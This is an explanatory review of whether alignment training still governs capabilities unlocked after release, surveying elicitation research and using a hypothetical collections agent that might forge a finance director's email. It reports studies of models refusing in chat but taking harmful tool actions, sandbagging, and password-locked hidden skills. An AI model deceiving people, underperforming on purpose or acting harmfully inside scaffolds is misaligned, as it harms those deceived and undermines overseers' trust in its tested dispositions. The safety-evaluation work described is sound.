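# Whether alignment training still governs AI capabilities unlocked after release

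## What it means to unlock a capability after release

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed after release. People keep improving released models without changing the weights. They write better prompts, connect the model to a browser or an email account, or let it run for longer, and it then does things nobody saw it do at launch. Before release, the developer puts the model through alignment training, which is fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers disagree about whether that training still governs the model's behavior once other people have made it far more capable.

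### From raw text to a working agent

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights when its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. Its training text includes scams as well as recipes, and it can continue either.

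Post-training then reshapes the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some rewards measure skill, such as whether code works or a sum is correct. Others are based on which answers people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and much of alignment training uses it. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so work on skill and work on conduct overlap.

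Alignment training aims to shape dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in certain ways, such as refusing harmful requests or following instructions. A disposition is separate from an ability. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), who use the word "propensity", give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

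A finished model does nothing until another program runs it. Engineers call that program a scaffold if it does more than pass messages back and forth. The scaffold, which is separate from the model's weights, sends the model a prompt with a goal, a list of available tools and the format for requesting one. The model only produces text. If part of that text follows the format, such as an email with an address and a body, that part is a tool call. The scaffold then carries out the action, in this case sending the email, adds the result to the next prompt and runs the model again.

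A product's weights may not stay fixed after release. Bengio and colleagues list continual fine-tuning among the things developers do after deployment, so the same product name can refer to several sets of weights over time. Whether a disposition carries over from one setting to another is a question about a single set of weights.

### A fraud in chat and a fraud in a loop

Suppose a company releases a chat model, and a user asks it to write an email that appears to come from a builder's steel supplier and tells the builder's accounts office to send the next payment to a new bank account. The model declines. Its alignment training included many similar requests, and human raters had preferred refusals.

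A year later, a software firm that had no part in the training runs the same weights in a loop with an email account and a browser, and sells the result as a collections agent. A customer tells the agent to get an overdue invoice paid by Friday. Nobody mentions fraud. The agent searches the old correspondence and finds a message from the debtor's clerk saying that she pays at once whenever her finance director writes to her. An email in the director's name would probably get the invoice paid, but would the agent send it?

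What the software firm did goes by several names. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper on the most advanced models, calls it a "post-deployment enhancement" and gives examples ranging from telling a model to think step by step to giving it a calculator or a search engine. It compares the model to a carpenter, whose overall abilities vary with her tools. The combined system gets better while the model itself hardly changes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the term "post-training enhancement" and sort the techniques into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among many candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques they surveyed helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold.

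However, both lists include fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes fine-tuning from inference-time enhancements, which change a model's inputs and organise its outputs. Elicitation, in the narrow sense that matters for carry-over, uses only inference-time methods (prompts, scaffolds, tools, repeated sampling and more computation) and leaves the weights unchanged.

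### Competence and coverage

Arguments about cases like the collections agent tend to conflate whether the competence to commit the fraud was already in the weights during alignment training with whether the alignment data ever exercised that competence. Exercising it means putting the model in situations where it could use the competence badly and rewarding it for not doing so. A model can have the competence during alignment training even if the alignment data never exercises it.

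In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if it can be quickly tuned to do the task well there, relative to learning it from scratch. Tuning includes rewriting the prompt. On this definition, any ability that a new prompt alone brings out, or that a little training recovers, was already in the weights as a latent capability. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which studies models instructed or trained to underperform, fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations is a strong way to recover the hidden performance.

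It is sometimes unclear whether a capability belongs to the model or to its scaffold, as when a model finds the right answer once in a hundred tries and a separate program picks it out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) concerns training rather than scaffolds, but it usefully distinguishes elicitation, which makes an already accessible behaviour more reliable, from creation, which extends what the model can reach at all. By that standard, the capability to find the once-in-a-hundred answer was already present. A forty-step plan is a less clear case if the model could do each step but had never combined them. That capability probably counts as present too, since every step came from the same weights, though one could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

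Alignment training can also cover a situation only partly, when the training data matches it in subject but not in form. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare a model inside a scaffold with the same model answering a short written question, and find four differences. The scaffolded model's inputs are long streams of mail, files and chat, whereas the written question makes the moral issue obvious. Its outputs are actions from an open-ended set, and steps that each look harmless may form a harmful sequence. It gets feedback over many turns and adapts to it. The scaffold's memory and planning prompts also change how the model processes its inputs. The collections agent's alignment data covered the subject, impersonating somebody for money, but hardly anything else about the situation.

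Competence and coverage vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Alignment data exercised the behaviour | Alignment data did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence in the weights** | Writing the supplier's fake email on request, in a chat | Sending the director's fake email, unasked, as a step towards payment |
| **Competence missing** | Breaking into the debtor's mail server: the model learned to refuse when it could not have done it anyway | Telephoning the clerk in the director's voice, through a voice-cloning tool that came out later |

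Developers had the fake email on request in mind when they designed alignment training. The unasked email resembles a documented problem. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that when the company trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment training was chat-based RLHF data without any agentic tool use. (In an agentic setting, a model takes several steps with tools and changes something outside the conversation.) That training had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but it was not enough for agents. Training for tool use and multi-step work usually aims at capability rather than alignment, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe, so a model can become competent at this work well before anyone has attended to how it behaves while doing it.

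A model can also learn to refuse a task before it can do it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. When a model learns a refusal this early, nobody has seen the refusal hold in a model that can do the task. A model that declines to break into a mail server when it has no means of starting might not decline once a tool has reduced the job to a single call.

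Elicitation does not change the model's weights, so any ability missing from them must come from a tool or from documents that the scaffold retrieves. Such an ability, like the cloned voice that the tool supplies, belongs to the combined system. Alignment data could not have included a voice tool that nobody had built, but the training data did contain frauds similar to deceiving a clerk over the telephone. People disagree about how much that helps.

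### Two answers

One answer is that dispositions from training carry over to the unlocked capability. A scaffold of this kind contains no second model, so the same weights that produced the refusal to write the supplier's email also process the inbox and produce each tool call. If training gave the model a general tendency against cheating people out of money, that tendency should show in all its output. A result from Anthropic fits this view. Training on a dataset of only chat conversations improved behaviour on a test in which the model calls tools on its own in an ethical dilemma, and the company's researchers described the improvement as surprising.

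The opposing answer is that alignment training did not cover the new inputs and actions. On inputs far from those used in training, a model's behaviour may owe more to the pretraining prior, the behaviour it falls back on from its pretraining text where later training gives no guidance. The optimistic answer assumes that a model that learned from a selection of desirable behaviours also behaves desirably inside the relevant scaffolds, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call "Training-Scaffold-generalization". They doubt this assumption, but concede that the evidence is preliminary and that the general size of the gap between chat models and agents remains unclear. They also point out that training a model inside one scaffold does not train it inside all the others that customers will build.

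If the chat model's dispositions carry over to the collections agent, the agent should refrain from using the clerk's remark about as reliably as the chat model declines to write scam emails. Otherwise, the refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to what the agent will do by Friday.

### What counts as a failure of carry-over

If the agent does send the forged email, we can conclude that its alignment training failed to carry over only if several conditions hold. The weights must be the ones alignment training produced, and the model must reliably show the disposition in the setting where training instilled it. The model must also be competent enough to have acted well in the new setting, and it must have acted badly without anyone attacking its safeguards.

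*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) comes close to the right design for testing whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use, because it presents each harmful request once as a plain chat prompt and twice in versions with tools. The models refused 44–76% of the harmful chat prompts and often failed to refuse the same requests in the tool version. A chat refusal rate of 44% is low, and only the requests a model refuses in chat can show whether refusal carries over.

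An attempted harmful action counts as a failure of the model's trained disposition, even if something blocks it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between unsafe advice, blocked tool calls, and changes that take effect. If a mail filter stops a model's forged message to a debtor, the debtor keeps its money, but the disposition has still failed.

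Incompetence can look similar from outside. The agent might misread a signature block and send an honest reminder under the director's name. The clerk is just as misled, but the problem is the agent's mistake, not its honesty. Shah and colleagues clearly demonstrate the difference in a simulated world where an agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot, steering capably around obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, even though its observations included them. It scored far worse than it would have by doing nothing.

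*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines capability misgeneralization as a system acting incompetently in unfamiliar conditions, and goal misgeneralization as a system competently advancing an unintended goal in those conditions. The earliest experimental cases of goal misgeneralization are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where an agent trained to collect coins could still get through game levels but no longer pursued the coins. A failure of carry-over is closely related to goal misgeneralization, but it includes any case where the agent could have acted well and did not, even if it pursued no coherent rival goal.

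*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that a wrong goal often comes with a loss of capability, which makes the two hard to tell apart in practice. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that models went ahead with came with a genuine refusal in words in the same turn. This finding is hard to classify. Perhaps the disposition to refuse affects what the model writes but not the calls it makes. Or perhaps the model does not fully understand that the call takes effect, which would be closer to incompetence.

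A user may also jailbreak the model, which means designing prompts to get past its safeguards. If the customer pastes in a jailbreak and the agent then forges the email, we need to check whether the same jailbreak works in a chat. If it does, the disposition was already breakable in chat, and the scaffold doesn't explain the forgery. A harmful request without a jailbreak is still a fair test, even though the user means harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried out the same actions inside an agent scaffold, with no jailbreak.

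Later fine-tuning also confounds the comparison, because it changes the weights that the developer aligned. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which leaked information in 4.6% of runs of a staged workplace scenario. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of it on synthetic records of multi-step tool use. Leaking rose to about 24% in a copy trained on adversarial records and in another trained on a filtered version of them, and to 15.5% in a copy trained on records that were benign from the start. These increases are a concern for anyone who builds agents this way, but they are not evidence about whether the original alignment training carries over. Only the 4.6% bears on that, and only if the unmodified model would refuse to leak when asked in a chat. The same problem could arise with the software firm in the invented case. If it had tuned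 the model on a few thousand collections emails before selling the agent, nobody could tell from the forged message alone whether alignment training had never governed the model's behavior in the agent loop or the tuning had eroded its effect.

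## How large the gains from elicitation are

New prompts and scaffolds often improve a released model substantially, so it matters whether alignment training still governs the capabilities they unlock. The size of the gain depends heavily on the task, and many published figures also include gains from further training.

### Gains measured in training compute

Researchers test enhancements on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and ten extra points on a mathematics test may not be worth the same as ten on a quiz. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, to get the same result. The calculation has four steps:

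1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach that second level without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A clear example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many, but Toolformer beat it on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. A model without tools would have needed more compute than GPT-3 to match those results, so fine-tuning Toolformer to use tools helped as much as increasing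 its training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, or around 0.1% of the original training.

The same model did less well on other tasks. In question answering, it still beat a model trained with about seven times its compute, but it showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it could call a translation tool.

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques:

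| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before | Changes weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on the SuperGLUE language benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times | No |
| Chain of thought: the model writes out its reasoning | About 9 on school mathematics | None | 10 times | No |
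| LATS: an agent that searches through many attempts | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times | No |
| Verifier: a model that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times | Yes, to make the verifier |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | Above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | About 0.31% | No change | Yes |

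InstructGPT, in the last row, is an early case of RLHF, so the largest gain in the table comes from a form of alignment training rather than from elicitation in the narrow sense. The measure also favours InstructGPT, because human raters judged the answers and the training had optimised for human ratings. Of the methods in the table, only few-shot prompting, chain of thought and LATS do not change the model's weights.

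Most of these numbers are lower bounds. When a small enhanced model beats a large plain one, the gain exceeds the ratio of their training compute, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. Other problems inflate the estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen benchmarks that suited their own techniques. The Toolformer estimate compares models from different families. The LATS estimate compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI had not published.

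The chain-of-thought figure comes from a family of models in which the largest had too little training for its size, which made scaling look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from other models, the gains on seven of eight benchmarks were equivalent to only 1.2 to 2 times more training compute. The eighth result was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The estimated gain from one technique can therefore range from a ninefold increase in compute to hardly any, depending on the models used. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), still describes the benefit of elicitation as comparable to five to twenty times more training compute. That range is a fair summary of the 2023 survey but a weak basis for predicting what a current model will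 gain.

### Better use of the same weights

A more direct approach is to keep the weights fixed and change only the program around them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, does this with a model OpenAI had just released. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by playing.

ARC Prize, which designs the benchmark, ran the model in two harnesses (scaffolds). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). The reasoning-effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

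| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

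The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With effort held equal, the gap is about 36 points at the maximum setting and about 80 at the low one. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes. More computation cannot explain this. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, and where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, they used 49% fewer tokens in total. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.)

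Those 36 points are probably not an ability that nobody had seen before release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI said it trains its models with both features and deploys them that way in its own products.

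OpenAI wrote this before it released Astra, so it is only indirect evidence of how the company trained Astra, but OpenAI probably kept the practice. If so, the Provider Adapter roughly reproduced Astra's training conditions, and the Standard harness removed some of them. The gap would then mostly measure how much capability an evaluator can miss by using a harness unfamiliar to the model, rather than how much outsiders can add after release. OpenAI could also have included long runs with retained reasoning in Astra's alignment training, which it could not have done with a scaffold invented later.

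Many people compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also printed this comparison, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so most of the apparent jump comes from the newer model.

Evidence on how much scaffold design matters is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied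 by only 4 to 6 points.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simple loop, which did worst in this comparison, also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the tool may account for part of the gap. Within Anthropic's family of models, the strongest gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

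METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by contrast, found no significant improvement from using AI companies' own coding products. METR tests how long a task AI agents can complete, usually running them in fairly simple scaffolds of its own, and skeptics suspected that the companies' products would do much better. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the METR scaffold it was compared with in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

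I would not read these results as a contradiction.

METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, whereas ARC Prize's Standard harness lacked the memory that Astra had probably learned to rely on. Improving a scaffold can help enormously if it is poor but may add little if it already works reasonably well.

### Larger budgets

An evaluator can also let a model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens. A simple scaffold summarised earlier work when the history grew long and let the model submit up to 999 answers.

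The effect is clearest in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures it by time horizon, defined as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best current models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

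AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

Extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret because the models received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded. That seems fair for a break-in, where an attacker normally knows whether it worked, but many other tasks provide no such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues therefore ran their other benchmarks both with and without it. Repeated submissions helped on all of them, and feedback on whether an answer was correct mattered most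 on a test of expert knowledge and a software test.

Inference scaling has diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so steady improvement required exponentially more tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds decreasing returns, and argues that training compute still limits what a model can do overall. However, AISI's runs were inexpensive even at 50 million tokens, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60.

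Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so estimates of how fast AI is improving depend on the budget used. For models released over the past year, AISI's cybersecurity trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

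*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes millions of tokens is sometimes only partly in the weights already. In its experiments, "student" models were trained to match a scaffolded "teacher" without the scaffold. Students of the same size performed worse than their teachers, although larger students and longer written reasoning could narrow or close the gap.

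The paper offers a mathematical explanation. A model that writes little reasoning before it answers can perform only a limited amount of step-by-step computation, whatever its weights. A scaffold that runs the model repeatedly to carry out a search can exceed that limit. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, an unproven statement from complexity theory which means, roughly, that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve certain search problems, such as finding a route through a network. The weights may therefore contain every step of a plan even though the model cannot produce the whole plan in one short answer.

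### Gains from outside the weights

Some of the improvement can depend on who builds the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), language models wrote scaffolds to help a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what other people think and believe. A scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22. On one of the two platforms tested, scaffolds from stronger models raised it by 0.31, compared with 0.17 for its own. GPT-5.4-mini could follow the better procedure but had not come up with it. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability allows for a rewritten prompt, so by that definition much of this ability was probably latent in the small model, even though stronger models wrote the instructions.

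Tools can supply abilities that no prompt would bring out. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to web search and laboratory robots. Given a short request such as "Synthesize ibuprofen", it researched a procedure and wrote the code to run the equipment. Davidson and colleagues did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain for systems like this, because no language model, however large, can do the task without tools.

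It is not always obvious which abilities come from a tool. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness with a sandbox where it could write and run code, and Astra built its own map readers, planners and search programs for each game. The sandbox ran these programs, but they came from Astra's weights.

METR notes that GPT-5-Codex, a separate OpenAI model fine-tuned for the Codex scaffold, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubts that the time horizon would more than double. Such a gain would not count as elicitation, because GPT-5-Codex has different weights.

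### Decisions before release

A developer deciding whether to release a model can test it only with the prompts, scaffolds and budgets that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available enhancements in tests for dangerous capabilities and treating the results as lower bounds. They also propose a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures, such as restricting access, before the model reaches the level considered dangerous. Later enhancements could then improve the model somewhat without making it dangerous.

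The first version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, from 2023, included a buffer of this kind. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and a capability threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protections must include a buffer beyond the capabilities an evaluation demonstrates, but that nobody can be certain how large it should be. AISI's results show how easily a buffer could be too small. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Under the 10% rule, that model would fail the task on the small budget and pass it on the large one, with the same weights and scaffold.

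Small token budgets are still useful for comparing models. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks time horizons, because without the cap models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. But developers should not treat the capped result as the most a model can do.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can rely less on the buffer, because it can monitor how customers use the model, restrict features that become dangerous, and repeat its tests when scaffolds improve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends periodic retesting, but only where the AI software remains secure. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them, and no test team can anticipate everything the research community might later invent. Davidson and colleagues point out that rules applying only to large training runs would also miss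 most of these improvements, because the improvements use so little compute.

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One, human-bounding elicitation, estimates the most that a person could achieve by misusing a model. For the collections agent, the developer could hire a team to pose as a dishonest customer and try to commit as much fraud as possible. If the team is at least as skilled and well resourced as the likely criminals, its results give a reasonable upper limit on the fraud those criminals could commit.

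Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns what the model itself might do when something in its new surroundings triggers dangerous behavior. In this example, the customer could be honest, but the clerk's remark in the inbox might lead the agent to forge an email. To estimate the worst case, the developer could replace the agent with a version that tries to commit fraud and see how much damage it does.

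One common way to test for dangerous capabilities is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Even this model might do worse in the test than it could in use, because it may have kept some tendency to avoid causing harm or may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can reduce this underperformance, but only if the model also underperforms on the training examples and the training penalises it for doing so.

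Both methods measure what an agent could do if its alignment training did not restrain it. A developer that wants to rely on that training as a safeguard has to test the released model itself, by giving it the inbox and the overdue invoice and checking whether it sends the email.

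## Whether elicitation reveals abilities that alignment training already shaped

The optimistic answer about the collections agent rests on the weights it shares with the chat model. Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The competence that a prompt, scaffold or longer run brings out was already in the weights during alignment training.
2. Alignment training changed those same weights.
3. The changed weights compute everything the model does inside the scaffold.
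4. So the dispositions from alignment training also govern the unlocked competence.

Nobody disputes that alignment training changes a model's weights, or that a scaffold runs the changed weights. But evidence is needed to show that the elicited abilities were already in the model, and that alignment training still governs how it uses them. The second claim needs its own evidence because a model can behave quite differently in two situations with the same weights.

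### Skills that a few examples recover

Hidden skills are hard to study because researchers rarely know which skills a model has but does not show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues therefore hid some on purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, a 7-billion-parameter coding model programmed about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without using the password.

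Fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Unlocking performance in either programming or mathematics also carried over to the other, even when the researchers had locked the two with different passwords.

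One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so the skill must have been in the weights already. Greenblatt and colleagues had made sure it was, and they warn that naturally hidden skills may be harder to bring out. Prompting did far worse than fine-tuning. Solved examples in the prompt did not help, and only prompts very close to the real password did. *The Elicitation Game*, which also used password-locked models, found fine-tuning the best method too, but solved examples worked fairly well there. Neither result covers tools or scaffolds.

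The password experiment also provides mixed evidence about dispositions. The habit of answering badly spread to subjects in which the researchers had never trained it, as would be expected if the shared-weights argument is right. But the locked model has two opposite behaviours in one set of weights, and a password determines which one appears, so shared weights do not guarantee shared behaviour.

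*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* restricts fine-tuning much further, training only a randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters hold 200 bytes, or two or three lines of text. That is too little to store a skill, so the training must be bringing out one that already exists. However, half is the best case, and some of the gap may reflect answer format rather than skill.

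The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the general claim. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model's weights θ, they define

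C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones and measured them, which gives an upper bound. A program can contain fine-tuning data, altered parameters or a prompt, so all these methods can be compared by program length. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of them.

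With a model fresh from pretraining, though, reaching the best scores could take megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. So pretraining seems to supply most of the ability, and post-training makes it easy to reach, presumably for outsiders who build scaffolds as much as for the developer.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, left the large model's weights alone. They had a base model write answers, and whenever it was unsure of the next token, a much smaller chat model supplied the next word. The small model contributed about a tenth of the tokens. Many were phrases such as "So, let's", which set the base model reasoning step by step. On a benchmark of school mathematics the scores were:

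| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model, 70 billion parameters | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 chat model, 7 billion parameters | 25.5 |
| The base model, nudged by the small chat model | 46.2 |
| Llama 2 chat model, 70 billion parameters | 48.5 |

The large base model could evidently do most of the mathematics already. This supports the first premise but is a problem for the argument as a whole, because the model that wrote nine tenths of the text had received no alignment training, which in this paper mainly means training to follow instructions. If alignment training affects a similarly small share of a chat model's tokens, it may have barely changed the computation behind the skilled part of the model's work.

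### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code only makes existing abilities more reliable, a model has nearly all of its abilities before alignment training begins. But the model may gain some abilities after much of its alignment training is over if this reinforcement learning creates new ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the version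 trained with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A model might guess the right number by luck if it gets enough tries. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. The solutions looked like ones the base model would often write anyway, but this check used only two problems. In contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend its abilities beyond those of its base model.

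Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what the fall means. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem in training and gets one right. If its true success rate is 1/8, then pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, about 10⁻¹⁵ short of 1. More training on that problem can barely raise the figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. The average can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

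When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times. These results are good evidence against treating the falling average as proof that the model learned nothing new. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities from nothing, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 in a row about three times out of four.

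Results on combining skills are more mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model that also trained on problems chained in pairs scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% for a model trained without the pairs. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests why results differ. In its experiments, reinforcement learning extended chaining to longer problems if the model had first seen worked two-part examples, and otherwise achieved nothing.

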